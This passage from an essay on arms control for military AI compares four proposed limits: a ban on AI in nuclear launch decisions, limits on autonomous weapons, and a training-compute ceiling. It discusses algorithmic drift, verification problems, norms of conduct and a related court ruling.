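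The statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this does not require a bad motive (The National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). If the ruling stands, an American supplier risks exclusion if it builds its own limit into a military model.

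This line also differs from "no gas" because Amodei tied it to the reliability of current systems, so it would presumably move as they improved. A single company's refusal doesn't bind anyone else, and Hegseth could turn to other suppliers.

### A ceiling on training compute

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models have to assess the risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not ban these models, and it exempts military systems. An arms control treaty could use a similar number as a ceiling.

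A fixed compute ceiling would quickly become less restrictive as algorithms improved. If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. With a threefold improvement each year, the same capability would need a ninth of the compute after two years. Under a ceiling of 10^25 operations, an army could then lawfully build a model that would have taken 9 × 10^25 operations when the treaty was signed. After five years, it could build one that would have taken 243 times the ceiling.

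*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). Over two years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 8 (range 3 to 28). In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the rate of improvement had reached about fourfold a year, which would be a factor of 16 over two years.

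Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the measured gain came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. A single yearly rate may therefore overstate the drift for small models. The estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to reason at length before it answers, which let more capable models stay under the ceiling.

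The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, by contrast, did not drift, because a kiloton meant the same thing in 1990 as in 1976. Negotiators could compensate for drift in a compute ceiling by lowering it every year, but they would have to agree on the rate, and each reduction would bring more civilian companies under the ceiling.

The ceiling would also miss most of the weapons in question. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, needs about 23 billion operations per training image. Training it typically means going through 1.28 million images 90 times, or about 2.7 × 10^18 operations, nearly four million times below the European threshold. Training software to recognise tanks from a drone may take little more than this. A compute limit is better suited to the large models that plan operations or find weaknesses in computer networks.

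Breaches of a limit at this scale would be hard to detect. An Nvidia H100 chip performs up to about 10^15 operations a second. If training runs at 40 per cent of that speed, 3,000 chips reach 10^25 operations in about 96 days. They would fit in one ordinary data centre, and an inspector who found them would still have to establish what they had been computing. Governments would also argue over what to count, because a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers and stay below the limit.

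### The argument for norms of conduct

Anderson and Waxman (2013), in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argued that a ban would not work. They expected autonomy to arrive in small steps, with no obvious moment to stop, and doubted that the states that mattered would obey. They also thought a ban might rule out weapons that would spare civilians. They wanted states to develop common standards and good practice gradually instead, starting before the technology had settled.

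Much of what has happened since fits their prediction, including the slow spread of automation in Ukraine. Their remedy has the same weakness as any standard, since enemies have no court to settle what good practice requires. Graded restrictions, which tighten as the danger to civilians grows, have this problem too, but they can still guide an army that wants to obey the law. Its own lawyers can apply them without the enemy's agreement.

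Some norms of conduct are themselves bright lines. *AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) suggested an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to aim guns at each other's ships in mock attacks. It also discussed keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas. If two governments agreed to keep all armed drones 20 kilometres from a border, a radar operator could see a breach without knowing whether software or a pilot was flying the drone. Such a rule would not restrict autonomy itself, and it would probably last only until the two sides went to war.

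### The four proposals compared

The tests do not count equally. Visibility matters most when an army would gain by cheating and much less when a government has its own reasons to keep to the limit.

| Test | No AI in nuclear launch decisions | No autonomous weapons that target people | No fully autonomous weapons | Ceiling on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to state | Yes | Yes | Yes, but rival phrases cover different weapons | Yes, as a number |
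| All-or-nothing | Yes for the order to fire, no for warning and advice | Mostly, with doubt over motorcycles and rifles | No, because supervision comes in degrees | No, because nothing marks one figure out from the next |
| Visible when broken | No | Partly, since the victim is visible but the chooser is not | No | Barely, since a data centre does not reveal what it computes |
| Separate from weapons that states mean to keep | Yes, if early warning stays outside | Largely, except for mines and automatic guns against infantry | No, because of ships' defensive guns and anti-radar weapons | No, because civilian companies train on the same chips |
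| Resistant to redefinition | Fairly, because it does not depend on a definition of AI | Fairly, unless armies claim to target the rifle | Poorly, because launching a weapon can count as human involvement | Poorly, because better algorithms erode the number |
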